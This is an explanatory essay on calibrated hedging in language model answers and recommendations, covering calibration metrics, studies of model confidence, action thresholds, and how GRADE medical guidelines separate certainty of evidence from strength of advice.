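# Calibrated hedging in AI recommendations and in factual answers

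## How confidence in words is measured on factual questions

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a question about a mushroom with "this mushroom is probably edible" or "you can probably eat it". The first is a claim about the mushroom, and a mycologist could check a few hundred such claims to see how often they are true. The second is a recommendation, and whether it is good advice depends on the species and on other things, such as how harmful a mistake would be.

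Hedges are words or phrases, such as "probably", "I'm not sure, but" and "you might consider", that weaken a statement or a piece of advice. Calibrated hedging means choosing hedges whose strength matches how much the reader should rely on what follows. Researchers have worked on this for factual answers since about 2022 and have decent tools for it. Much less is settled for recommendations, and most of the available tools come from the work on factual answers.

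### The basic measures

Verbalized confidence is confidence that a model states in its output, as a number ("85%") or in words ("fairly likely"). A hedge on a factual claim is a loose form of it. The main alternative is token confidence. A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token, so a researcher with access to those probabilities can compute how probable the model's answer was. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) pointed out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that this measures the probability of one wording rather than of the claim itself. If a claim has twenty good paraphrases, each can have a low probability even when their combined probability is high.

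Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and frequency. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition for perfect calibration, in essence, as

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Of the answers given 80%, in other words, 80% are right. No finite test can check this at every value of *p*, so researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by how many answers each bin holds:

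$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

The Brier score skips the bins and takes the squared error of every single answer, with *y* = 1 for a right answer and *y* = 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both the Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE). Unlike ECE, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by stating the true chance that its answer is right. If that chance is *q* and the model states *p*, the expected penalty is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on *p*, and it is zero when *p* = *q*.

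Discrimination is a separate property that describes how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

### Ten invented answers

Take ten trivia answers, six right and four wrong, and three imaginary models that give these same ten answers with different confidence.

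Model A states 90% confidence for five answers, of which four are right, and 50% for the other five, of which two are right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.1 in both bins, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1. For the Brier score, the four right answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each, the wrong one contributes 0.81, and the five answers at 50% contribute 0.25 each. The total is 2.10, or 0.21 per answer. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 of them and ties in 10, so AUROC is 17/24, counting each tie as half.

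Model B states 60% for everything. All ten answers land in one bin, where confidence is 0.6 and accuracy is 0.6.

Model C's confidence is 99% on each right answer and 95% on each wrong one. With ten bins, both values also fall in the same bin, where the average confidence is 97.4% and the accuracy is 60%.

| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 90% or 50% | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
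| B: always 60% | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| C: 99% or 95% | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

Model B is perfectly calibrated by ECE, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know which four answers to double-check. Model C is very overconfident, but a user who noticed the pattern could sort its answers by confidence and find every mistake.

Both patterns occur in practice. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step through a set of school mathematics problems, got 93.6% of them right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was low, at 0.064, but its confidence gave no indication of which answers were wrong. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports a result closer to model C. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chances of solving 87 open problems in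 geometric analysis before attempting them. Its estimates averaged 0.617, but it solved only nine problems, a rate of 0.103. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have received for estimating 50% on every problem. Its AUROC was still 0.714, and four of the nine problems it solved were among the 17 it had rated at 75% or above. Nine successes are too few for a reliable AUROC, but the overconfidence is clear.

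A method can score well on every measure in the table even if its confidence doesn't depend on the answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulates a confidence estimator that knows how hard each question is but ignores the answer. It scored 0.01 on ECE, 0.17 on Brier and 0.83 on AUROC. The paper also tests ten real methods on eleven models. For most of them, including verbalized confidence, the confidence barely changed when a model gave an answer with a different meaning to the same question. A "probably" from such a model may therefore reflect how hard the question is more than how likely the answer is to be right.

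### From trained confidence to prompted confidence

This line of research developed around question answering, largely because answers are easy to mark. Guo and colleagues studied classifiers, mostly of images, and found that newer networks were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. Lin and colleagues extended the problem to language and introduced the term "verbalized probability". They fine-tuned GPT-3, which was bad at arithmetic in predictable ways, on about 10,000 of its own answers to addition and subtraction problems. They labeled each answer with GPT-3's actual success rate on that type of problem, so the model learned to express low confidence on the types it usually got wrong. They then tested it on different material.

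On questions with several correct answers ("name any prime number below 208"), the trained model's Brier score was 0.22, better than the 0.34 for a constant guess and 0.37 for token confidence. On multiplication and division, it did no better than the constant guess and worse than token confidence. Still, the experiment was the first to show that a model could learn to express calibrated confidence in its own answers in words.

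A year later, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) showed in *Just Ask for Calibration* that special training was not strictly necessary. They prompted ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2 for a guess and a probability on trivia, science exam questions and questions that play on common misconceptions. Developers had tuned these models on human ratings of their replies, which tends to make token confidence less well calibrated. The stated probabilities were often better calibrated than those estimated by sampling each model's answer ten times. For GPT-4 on trivia, ECE was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for sampled confidence. On the misconception questions, both were poorly calibrated, at 0.350 and 0.445.

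In the same experiment, Tian and colleagues also had the models choose from a list of phrases running from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". They converted the phrases to numbers in two ways, using either a survey of what 123 people take such phrases to mean or how often each phrase had accompanied a right answer on a separate batch of questions. For GPT-4 on the misconception questions, ECE was 0.241 with the survey values and 0.082 with the measured frequencies. On science questions it fell from 0.148 to 0.028, and on trivia the two conversions gave similar results. This suggests that GPT-4 used its phrases fairly consistently, but that on harder questions its accuracy did not match what a human reader would expect from them.

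Xiong and colleagues got less encouraging results across five models and eight datasets. The models' stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, much as people express confidence. GPT-4 had the best average AUROC, at only 0.627. Better prompts lowered ECE but did little to improve discrimination. Asking the same question five times and counting how often the answers agreed improved discrimination much more. For GPT-3.5 on the school mathematics problems, this raised AUROC from 0.548 to 0.927.

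Newer models do better, but not consistently. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave fifteen models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of which could be answered correctly only by luck. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. One of them was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367 despite being one of the newest Google models tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also got the most questions right, 82.7%, but the paper's main finding is that its calibration was not the best of the fifteen. This is less certain than it sounds, because the ECE differences between the leading models are about as large as the variation from run to run. Among less accurate models, calibration differs widely even when accuracy is similar.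 GPT-5 Nano and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both got about 71% right, but their Brier scores were 0.133 and 0.183.

### How much depends on the procedure

Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated than confidence estimated by sampling, while other teams have found token confidence better on uncommon questions. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, showed how easily the measuring procedure can produce such disagreements. They tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, for 20 combinations. For each question, they kept the model's answer, its stated confidence and the grade of right or wrong fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. The bare version of this text was the question followed by "Answer:". The other version was the full prompt that had originally produced the answer, including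 the request for a guess and a probability.

Average token confidence in the same answers rose from 0.149 to 0.732. With the bare text, the ECE of stated confidence and the ECE of token confidence differed by 0.304 on average, and switching to the full prompt changed that difference by 0.287. For AUROC, the difference was 0.145 and it changed by 0.189. In 8 of the 20 combinations, under either measure, the switch clearly reversed which kind of confidence looked better.

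Rescaling cannot explain this, because AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked, and the AUROC of token confidence rose in all 20 combinations. Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction. A prompt that asked only for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, was enough to eliminate the average AUROC advantage of stated confidence. The effect was at least as large in four bigger models of up to 72 billion parameters. The choice of bins, a common criticism of ECE, mattered little here, since other ways of estimating calibration error changed the gap by at most 0.027 on average.

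Chatbot users never see token probabilities, but the confidence that models state is fragile too. Kim and Kang supplied answers for the models to rate. On the trivia set, swapping one accepted form of a correct answer for another moved stated confidence by 0.114, while swapping a correct answer for a plausible wrong one moved it by only 0.074. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that models assign up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers that a user provides. The response scale in the prompt also affects stated confidence, an effect that Dai and Wang (2026) studied in *Rescaling confidence*.

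It is unclear how far this applies to the strongest models, since Kim and Kang tested only open models, on short answers, without any reasoning beforehand. The effect nearly disappeared for four of their five models in a multiple-choice format. Even so, a calibration figure depends on the prompt and the marking rule as well as the model, and none of the prompts in these experiments resembles a conversation in which someone asks for advice.

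### What a quiz supplies

All of these measures require someone to mark the answers. Trivia questions have an answer key before the model sees them, but marking is still awkward. Tian and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decide whether a reply matched the key, and Kim and Kang found that a stricter matching rule alone could move the ECE gap by 0.181. Khaitan and colleagues had no key for their open conjectures, but they had machine-checked proofs and specialists in the field. Neither is available for a question like "should I take this job?". Even if the person takes the job and regrets it, nobody learns how staying would have turned out.

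A quiz question has one correct answer, or a short list of them. Xiong and colleagues restricted their study to questions with a unique true answer and left open-ended ones for later. A request for advice often has several defensible answers, so two sensible advisers can disagree without either being wrong.

ECE and the Brier score treat a wrong answer about a capital city the same as a wrong answer about a drug dose. Many tests ignore confidence altogether. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed the evaluations on popular leaderboards and found only one that gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tried to account for the consequences of errors. Their score assumes a user who either accepts an answer or ignores it, and who loses more from confident errors. A wrong answer at 90% confidence scores −1.40 and one at 99%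 scores −3.62, while the Brier penalty rises only from 0.81 to 0.98. Models with similar ECE can get very different results on this score. But Wu and colleagues had to average over a range of possible penalties, because a quiz question has no built-in penalty for a wrong answer, unlike a question about whether to eat a mushroom.

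## What a hedge on a recommendation refers to

Suppose a woman's car keeps slipping out of gear, and a chatbot tells her that she should probably have the gearbox repaired. This "probably" could refer to at least five things.

The facts may be in doubt, since the fault could be in the clutch. Even if the diagnosis is right, the outcome may be in doubt, because repaired gearboxes in old cars sometimes fail again. Even a repair that is likely to work may be a worse choice than an alternative such as buying a used car or taking the train. Her values and circumstances matter too, and the chatbot may know nothing about her savings, her commute or how much she would mind a breakdown. Finally, a good plan can still fail if the garage does the repair badly.

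She could act on any of these doubts, but in a different way for each. A mechanic can test the gearbox, a warranty covers some of the risk that the repair fails, and she can spend an hour comparing the alternatives in used-car listings. Only she knows how much a breakdown would matter. She can't tell from the word "probably" alone which of these is worth her time.

Medical guideline panels face the same doubts. In *GRADE guidelines*, which advises panels on presenting recommendations, Andrews, Guyatt and colleagues (2013) give several examples. A panel could firmly recommend measuring a kidney patient's urine every hour if the alternative is once a day, but less firmly if the alternative is every two hours. Advice on surgery for a narrowed neck artery might depend on how long ago the patient's symptoms began. In another example, two panels used the same trial to compare aspirin with clopidogrel,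 a more expensive drug that also prevents clots. The stroke panel recommended clopidogrel because it put a high value on a small reduction in strokes, while the panel for diseased leg arteries recommended aspirin because it put a high value on avoiding large costs for small benefits. Andrews and colleagues consider both recommendations appropriate, given those values. Because the panels differed in their values, better calibration on the facts would not have made them agree.

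### The action threshold

For a simple choice between acting and not acting, it is possible to work out how likely success must be before acting makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that acting turns out to be right. Let *G* be the gain if it is right and *L* the loss if it is wrong, both relative to not acting. Not acting then has a value of zero, and the expected value of acting is

$$pG - (1-p)L.$$

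Acting is at least as good as not acting when this is zero or more. Moving the terms around gives *p*(*G* + *L*) ≥ *L*, and so

$$p \ge \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

The right-hand side is the action threshold. If we call it *p\**, the expected value of acting can also be written as

$$(G+L)(p-p^*).$$

So the strength of the case for or against acting depends on the total stakes and on how far the probability is from the threshold. Three cases show that you can conclude very little from the probability alone.

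| Action | *p* | *G* | *L* | Threshold | Expected value of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat a mushroom that is 90% likely to be edible | 0.90 | 1 | 1000 | 0.999 | −99.1 |
| Take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 30% | 0.30 | 9 | 1 | 0.10 | +2 |
| Take a side road that is 52% likely to be clear | 0.52 | 4 | 4 | 0.50 | +0.16 |

If a mushroom is probably edible, the right advice can still be a firm "don't eat it". Suppose a poisoning is 1,000 times as bad as a pleasant supper is good. Eating the mushroom is then worthwhile only if the chance that it is safe is above 99.9%. Carrying the hedge over from the fact to the advice gives "you can probably eat it", which is terrible advice even if the belief behind it is well calibrated.

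In the umbrella example, it probably won't rain, but the right advice is still a firm "take it". On a scale of inconvenience, carrying the umbrella counts as 1 and getting soaked as 10, so taking it leaves you 9 better off if it rains and 1 worse off if it doesn't. That makes taking it the better choice whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. The advice is the same whether the chance is 15% or 60%, so the forecast could be badly off without changing the advice, which is a good reason to give it without a hedge.

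The side road saves four minutes if it is clear and adds four if it isn't. On average, taking it saves about ten seconds, so "You might try the side road" is about the right strength for the recommendation.

When more is at stake, finding out more can be valuable even if the options are nearly tied. If *G* and *L* are both 1,000 and *p* is still 0.52, acting is better by 40 on average. Someone who knew beforehand whether acting was right would act only in the good cases and gain 520 on average, so the information is worth up to 480. Both this case and the side road call for weak advice, but the adviser means "either will do" about the side road and "find out more before you choose" here. If the adviser says only "maybe", the reader can't tell which is meant.

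All of this assumes the adviser knows *G* and *L*, but often only the person asking does. For someone in a good waterproof coat, the harm from a soaking might be 2 instead of 10. The threshold then rises to 50%, and with the same forecast the right advice is to leave the umbrella at home. A chatbot with perfectly calibrated forecasts would still give one of these two people bad advice if it told them both the same thing.

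### What a calibrated recommendation could be calibrated to

For factual answers, the target of calibration is how often the answers are right. A recommendation has at least four possible targets, which can give very different numbers for the same advice. In the table, "expected loss" means how far an action falls short, on average, of the best action in hindsight.

| Possible target | "Take the umbrella" | "Don't eat the mushroom" | Data that would score it |
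|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 100% (the person stays dry) | 100% (no poisoning) | What happened to people who took the advice |
| Probability that the action is best | 30% | 10% | The outcome of every option in the same case |
| Share of informed people who would choose it | Presumably almost everyone | Presumably almost everyone | A survey of people who know the relevant facts |
| Expected loss | 0.7, against 2.7 for leaving it | 0.9, against 100 for eating it | The outcome of every option, and a value for each outcome |

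Probability of success is the closest to what researchers already measure on factual questions. If a model says that a repair has an 80% chance of lasting two years, someone can follow up a few hundred repairs and calculate ECE as usual. But someone has to define success first, and the probability can depend mostly on that definition. A high probability of success therefore doesn't show that the advice is worth following. If success means avoiding poison, advice not to eat a wild mushroom always succeeds, but so does advice not to eat one from the supermarket.

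The probability that an action is best takes the alternatives into account, but it ignores how much better or worse they are. If a mushroom has a 10% chance of being poisonous, avoiding it turns out to be the best choice only 10% of the time, but it's still clearly right. Similarly, if a town has twenty equally good restaurants, each has a 5% chance of being the best one tonight, and an adviser who recommended any of them with 5% confidence would alarm people for no reason.

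Expected loss avoids both problems and is the quantity that the threshold formula implies. It is also the hardest target to meet, because it requires a value for each outcome on a common scale. People can judge a side road by the minutes it adds or saves, but it's much harder to put a number on a stroke or on leaving a job one loves.

If a hedge refers to the share of informed people who would choose the action, researchers can check it without waiting for the outcome. They could explain a decision thoroughly to 200 people in the relevant situation and count how many choose each option. The model's wording would be calibrated in this sense if, for example, 95% of people chose the option when the model said "you should definitely" and 60% did when it said "you might consider". But informed people can all be wrong, since they know only what current evidence shows. The count also depends on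 who takes part and how the researchers explain the options.

### Why outcomes make poor marks

Even where everyone agrees on the target, outcomes are a misleading guide to whether a single piece of advice was good. Someone who takes an umbrella on the advice above will not need it on 70% of such days. Of 1,000 people who ignore the warning and eat such a mushroom, about 900 will enjoy their supper and conclude that the warning was overcautious. The other 100 lose 1,000 each, which makes the group's net loss 99,100. Rating the advice by asking people afterwards whether it had turned out to be right would penalize the adviser in both cases.

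Excellent advice can also end badly in medicine, where a patient may die from following it. Andrews and colleagues describe a guideline that recommends clot-dissolving drugs after a stroke. The drugs improve patients' long-term functioning but also increase bleeding soon after treatment, and some of that bleeding is fatal.

Averaging over many cases reduces the effect of bad luck, but it doesn't show what would have happened under the other option. This matters less when someone can work out the other outcome afterwards. Rain falls whether or not anyone takes an umbrella, and a mycologist can identify a mushroom that nobody has eaten, but nobody can find out what would have happened if the woman with the gearbox had chosen differently.

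Comparing her with people who bought a used car doesn't solve the problem, because those people probably differed from her to begin with, for example in how bad their old cars were. A randomized trial avoids this by assigning people to options by chance, but it gives an average for a group, and most everyday decisions will never be tested in a trial.

High thresholds are also hard to verify. To justify eating wild mushrooms in the example above, a model's "safe" would have to be right more than 99.9% of the time. Showing this with 95% confidence would require checking about 3,000 mushrooms the model called safe and finding none poisonous. A few hundred checks would be enough for an ordinary calibration test, but they can't distinguish a model that meets this threshold from one that falls dangerously short. ECE with ten bins doesn't help either, because it puts 92% and 99.9% in the same bin.

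### How GRADE separates evidence from advice

Medical guideline panels have had to give advice under these conditions for decades, and many of them now use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). According to *Striving for High‐Quality Clinical Guidelines*, more than 100 organizations have adopted it, including the World Health Organization (WHO). Its central idea is to rate the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. The certainty can be high, moderate, low or very low. The recommendation can be strong or weak, and for or against a treatment.

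The certainty rating has become more closely tied to decisions. According to Murad, Mayer and colleagues, the GRADE working group has since 2017 defined the rating as certainty that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a given range. A panel can therefore be very certain that a drug helps enough to matter while having only a rough idea of how much it helps.

GRADE defines the strength of a recommendation in two ways that sound alike but correspond to different targets in the table above. Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues (2008), in *Going from evidence to recommendations*, define it as how confident one can be, across the patients concerned, that the desirable effects outweigh the undesirable ones. This resembles the probability that the action is best. Andrews and colleagues repeat that definition and add a practical test, under which a recommendation is strong if all or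 almost all informed people would choose the recommended option, and weak if most would but a substantial number would not.

Folate supplements before and during pregnancy warrant a strong recommendation because they prevent severe defects of the brain and spine, are cheap, and have no proven adverse effects. Chemotherapy after surgery for early breast cancer gets a weak recommendation because, although most women would choose it, an appreciable number feel that a small possible gain in survival isn't worth the side effects. Many of the women who refuse it may fully understand the evidence.

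*A guide for health professionals to interpret and use recommendations in guidelines* (2016) lists four grounds for a weak recommendation: a close balance between good and bad consequences, uncertainty about the effects, uncertain or varying patient values, and questionable value for money. Only uncertainty about the effects is a matter of weak evidence, so a recommendation can be weak even when the evidence is strong. For example, good trials show that taking blood thinners for more than a year after a first spontaneous clot in a deep vein reduces the risk of another, but the drugs can cause bleeding and need regular monitoring, so a recommendation to give them to every such patient is weak.

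The reverse combination, a strong recommendation based on low-certainty evidence, is more controversial. In *Core GRADE 7*, the current version of the rules, Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) say that panels should generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate, and conditional (weak) ones when it is low, except in special circumstances. WHO, for example, strongly recommended the antiviral drug oseltamivir for avian influenza on evidence of low or very low certainty. The threshold formula suggests why such exceptions are needed. If a disease is often fatal and the drug's harms are modest, *L* is small compared with *G*, and even a fairly low chance that the drug works is enough to justify using it.

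GRADE also discourages panels from declining to make a recommendation. Andrews and colleagues argue that a clinician has to advise the patient anyway, usually after studying the evidence less than the panel has, so a weak recommendation is better than none. They allow an exception when the options differ so much that knowing what patients typically value is of little help. For example, adults with thalassemia major, an inherited blood disorder, may have to choose between a transplant that could cure them but carries about a 33% risk of early death, and continued treatment with an uncertain prognosis. A panel might reasonably recommend only that doctor and patient discuss the options.

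### Whether readers recover the intended strength

Distinguishing strong from weak advice helps little if readers miss the difference. In *"Might" or "suggest"?*, Akl, Guyatt and colleagues (2012) tested three ways of wording the distinction on medical residents in Canada and the United States, and 341 of 441 responded. They randomly assigned each resident to one pair of phrases: "we recommend" and "we suggest", "clinicians should" and "clinicians might", or "we recommend" and "we conditionally recommend". Each resident read one strong and one weak recommendation and chose a hypothetical course of action for each. The researchers then judged whether each choice suited the strength of the recommendation.

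No pair was clearly better than the others. Which one did best depended on the strength of the recommendation and whether it was for or against a treatment. More worryingly, most residents responded to strong recommendations with choices that suited weak ones. Guideline writers had chosen these phrases to convey strength, yet "we recommend" did not come across as firm, even to doctors. Akl and colleagues conclude that guideline writers should state explicitly what strength their wording stands for.

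A larger, more recent survey found almost the opposite. Griebenow, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence-informed language*, asked 1,081 doctors and 539 medical students in German-speaking countries what they would do after each of GRADE's four types of recommendation, and how many of 100 eligible patients they would treat. For a strong recommendation in favor, 87% said they would treat every eligible patient, and the average number was 88. For a weak recommendation in favor, the average was 46 (standard deviation 25), and about a quarter of the participants felt unable to give a number.

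The difference in how people read strong advice may come from how the studies were set up. Griebenow and colleagues showed everyone all four types of recommendation in a fixed order, strongest first, which made the scale obvious. The residents saw only two recommendations. A chatbot user is closer to the residents' situation, typically seeing one recommendation with nothing to compare it to.

The spread for weak advice reflects differences between doctors, since they were all considering the same unspecified 100 patients. GRADE intends variation between patients, who will choose differently when advice is weak. With a spread between doctors, a patient's treatment would depend on which doctor she saw. And if weak means that most informed people would choose the treatment, the average should be above 50. On that reading, the participants took weak advice to be weaker than intended. However,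 the survey did not use a representative sample, and its participants had no details about the treatment or the patients.

The word "weak" is part of the problem. In interviews for *Clinical practice guideline recommendation summaries for pediatric oncology health care professionals*, some participants took it to mean "no better than a random recommendation" or "a failure". Adding a sentence to explain the term did not help. *Using GRADE methodology for the development of public health guidelines* reports that public health panels have worried that policymakers would use the word as an excuse to do nothing, and that one such panel switched to "conditional". This term has the advantage of prompting readers to ask what the condition is.

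Vague wording and weak advice are separate problems, although a hedge can cause both. "Offer the treatment if clinically appropriate" leaves the doctor to work out when it is appropriate. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* cites an older finding by Grol and colleagues that Dutch general practitioners followed vague recommendations 35% of the time and clear ones 67%. Symbols may convey the strength of a recommendation better than numbers do. *Symbols were superior to numbers for presenting strength of recommendations* (2007) reports a randomized trial with 84 members of the public, in which 74% understood the symbols and 14% understood the numbers.

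One could avoid these problems by giving people the evidence without a recommendation and letting them decide. In *Do clinicians want recommendations?*, Neumann, Alonso-Coello and colleagues (2018) tested this approach with 496 clinicians in ten countries. Each clinician read two scenarios with evidence of low or very low certainty. One scenario came with only a summary of the evidence, and the other with a summary and a GRADE recommendation.

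In most scenarios, fewer than half of the clinicians answered all four questions about the evidence correctly, and the recommendation did not improve their understanding. In a scenario about compression stockings for long-distance travelers, understanding was worse with the recommendation (44%) than without it (57%). But recommendations changed what the clinicians intended to do. With the recommendation, 79% would have advised oseltamivir for avian influenza, compared with 54% of those who saw only the evidence. Of those who saw only the evidence, 84% thought the benefits outweighed the harms, so many of them believed this without concluding that they should advise the drug. In a scenario about people prone to clots but without symptoms, 91% followed a recommendation against aspirin, and 85% reached the same decision from the evidence alone. This difference is small, and the test that found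 it significant used the full four-point scale from "yes" to "no".

So a recommendation has an effect separate from that of the information behind it. That makes its strength matter more, because many readers will act on the advice without being able to check it against the evidence. But in their trial, Neumann and colleagues measured intended actions only for strong recommendations, because weak ones allow more than one valid choice and there was no right answer to score against. Many of the researchers were also members of the GRADE working group, and they recruited the clinicians at teaching hospitals.

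### Objections to two levels

Andrews and colleagues accept that strength is really a continuum, which GRADE cuts in two. The cost of the cut is easy to see in a guideline that puts numbers on it. The panel behind *Consensus on the diagnosis and treatment of adult necrotizing fasciitis (2025 edition)* called a recommendation strong if at least 90% of its experts agreed with it, and weak if 60% to just under 90% did. Agreement of 61% and 89% therefore gets the same label, while 89% and 90% get different ones. (The panel also counted experts' agreement, which is not the same as the choices of informed patients.)

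Two levels of recommendation, strong and weak, are defended on the grounds that they match two ways of behaving. After a strong recommendation, a doctor can spend less time on whether to treat and more on helping the patient stick to the treatment. After a weak one, the doctor should spend the time finding out what the patient wants. Policymakers can usually adopt a strong recommendation as policy, while a weak one calls for debate. A seven-point scale would need seven different responses from readers, which are hard to think of. The survey by Griebenow and colleagues gives this defense some support. Participants could describe their response to a weak recommendation as treating "selected patients" or only "considering" treatment, but these finer descriptions did not correspond to clearly different numbers of patients.

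Mercuri, Baigrie and Upshur (2018), in *Going from evidence to recommendations*, raise a more basic objection about how panels arrive at a level. They argue that GRADE has detailed rules for grading evidence but no rule for combining the grade with patients' preferences, harms and costs, which are all on different scales. In the terms used above, GRADE helps a panel estimate *p* but leaves *G* and *L* to the panel's judgement. Mercuri and colleagues doubt that this is much better than a committee of experts reaching a consensus.

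*Grading Quality of Evidence and Strength of Recommendations* had already defended GRADE on similar grounds against an earlier critic, Kavanagh. It said that some of his criticism would be fair if GRADE were a measuring instrument, but described GRADE as a framework for making judgements explicit. This is a reasonable reply, and the aspirin case supports it, since a reader can see exactly why the two panels disagreed. But the reply also concedes a lot, because if the label reports a judgement, nothing in the system guarantees that "strong" means the same thing from one panel to the next.

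There is evidence that panels stretch the label "strong". *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014) documents the pattern its title describes, and notes that panelists are sometimes reluctant to issue weak recommendations. Some of these strong recommendations may be justified in the same way as the one for oseltamivir. But a panel that fears readers will ignore weak advice has an incentive to call its advice strong, and readers who notice will start to discount the word.

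Griebenow and colleagues suggest replacing summary labels for weak advice with a description of the patients who are likely to benefit most. Andrews and colleagues quote a similar example from UpToDate, a reference work for doctors. For most healthy patients with achalasia, a disorder that makes swallowing difficult, UpToDate suggests surgery over stretching the muscle with a balloon. It adds that the balloon is a reasonable choice for patients who want to avoid surgery and the acid reflux that often follows it, and who accept a higher risk that the treatment fails. A patient who reads this learns what the doubt is about and whether it applies to her, which she could not learn from "you should probably have surgery".

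## Whether calibration on questions carries over to advice

Most advice rests partly on facts, so one might expect a model with calibrated confidence about facts to give calibrated advice too. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) make the best theoretical argument for this in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They judge a text by the decisions a reader can make with it, and they prove that under certain conditions a calibrated text leads to good decisions.

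### From text to forecast to decision

Suppose a doctor asks a model to write a note on a patient's case and uses it to choose a treatment. The best treatment depends on which condition the patient has. From the note, she forms a forecast, such as 80% for condition A and 20% for condition B. She calculates the expected loss of each treatment under this forecast and picks the one with the lowest.

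Band and colleagues call a model linguistically calibrated for a particular reader if the forecasts that reader makes from its texts are calibrated. They therefore don't need to define calibration for each of the differently hedged claims that a long text can contain.

To see why this helps her, take all the patients for whom she makes the same forecast *p*. Let *ℓ*(*a*, *y*) be the loss from treatment *a* when the true condition is *y*, and let *p<sub>y</sub>* be the probability that she gives to *y*. Because the forecast matches the actual frequencies in this group, the average loss from any treatment is exactly what she calculated:

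$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(a,Y) \mid \text{forecast} = p] = \sum_y p_y\,\ell(a,y).$$

So the treatment that looks best under her forecast is the best single choice for the group. The same is true of every other group, so no other rule based on the same forecasts would do better on average. Band and colleagues, who build on an earlier result by Zhao and colleagues, call this "no regret". The doctor also knows in advance how large her average loss will be.

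If calibration is imperfect, her regret is still limited. Suppose treating gains 4 if the patient has condition A and loses 6 if not, which puts the action threshold at 0.6. At a forecast of 80% she treats, expecting to gain 2 per patient. If only 50% of these patients have the condition, she actually loses 1 per patient and would have done better not to treat. A miscalibrated forecast leads to the wrong choice only if the threshold lies between the forecast and the true frequency. For a choice between acting and not acting, it follows that

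$$\text{average regret} \le (G+L) \times \text{average calibration gap}.$$

Here the gap is 0.3 and *G* + *L* is 10, so the regret could have reached 3. For the mushroom in the earlier example, *G* + *L* is 1,001. An average gap of 0.01 would be excellent in a quiz, but it allows a regret of about 10 per mushroom, ten times the value of the supper.

"No regret" is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds. A model that gives every patient the same calibrated forecast, like model B in the trivia example, satisfies it without helping the doctor identify which patients are ill.

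The guarantee also depends on which probabilities are calibrated. It covers any loss function if the probabilities of all possible answers are calibrated, but researchers usually compute ECE using only the probability of the most likely answer. Band and colleagues show that when this weaker kind of calibration holds, the guarantee covers decisions in which the reader either commits to an answer or abstains, every wrong answer is equally bad, and abstaining carries a fixed loss. A quiz with a "pass" option meets these conditions, but a doctor's diagnosis doesn't, because mistaking a heart attack for indigestion is much worse than the reverse.

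### How the trained model did

Band and colleagues also trained a model to write such texts. They started with Llama 2 7B, a small open model, and taught it to imitate summaries in which the confidence of each claim reflected how often the claim appeared across several drafts. They then rewarded it for paragraphs that led a simulated reader to assign a high probability to the right answer. The reward was the logarithm of that probability, a proper scoring rule like the Brier score.

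The researchers then told human readers to ignore their own knowledge and answer trivia questions using the paragraphs. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the readers' forecasts was 0.116, compared with 0.404 when they read paragraphs from a version trained only for factual accuracy. They answered about 60% of the questions correctly in both cases, so the readers had become better at judging when to trust the text.

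The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. With a simulated reader, ECE was 0.108 on trivia, 0.213 on science exam questions and 0.342 on biomedical questions, compared with 0.367, 0.439 and 0.620 for the version trained for accuracy. Still, an ECE of 0.342 is poor, and these were all factual questions. In a further test on biographies, the researchers first removed subjective claims, which would include much advice. No reader in these tests had to make a decision, so the link to decisions comes entirely from the theorem.

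### Which assumptions advice breaks

The theorem applies only if calibration holds for the questions that people's decisions depend on. Band and colleagues used quiz questions in place of these and suggest that a more representative collection would help. But the woman with the faulty gearbox needs to know things like how long her car would last after the repair, which no quiz covers.

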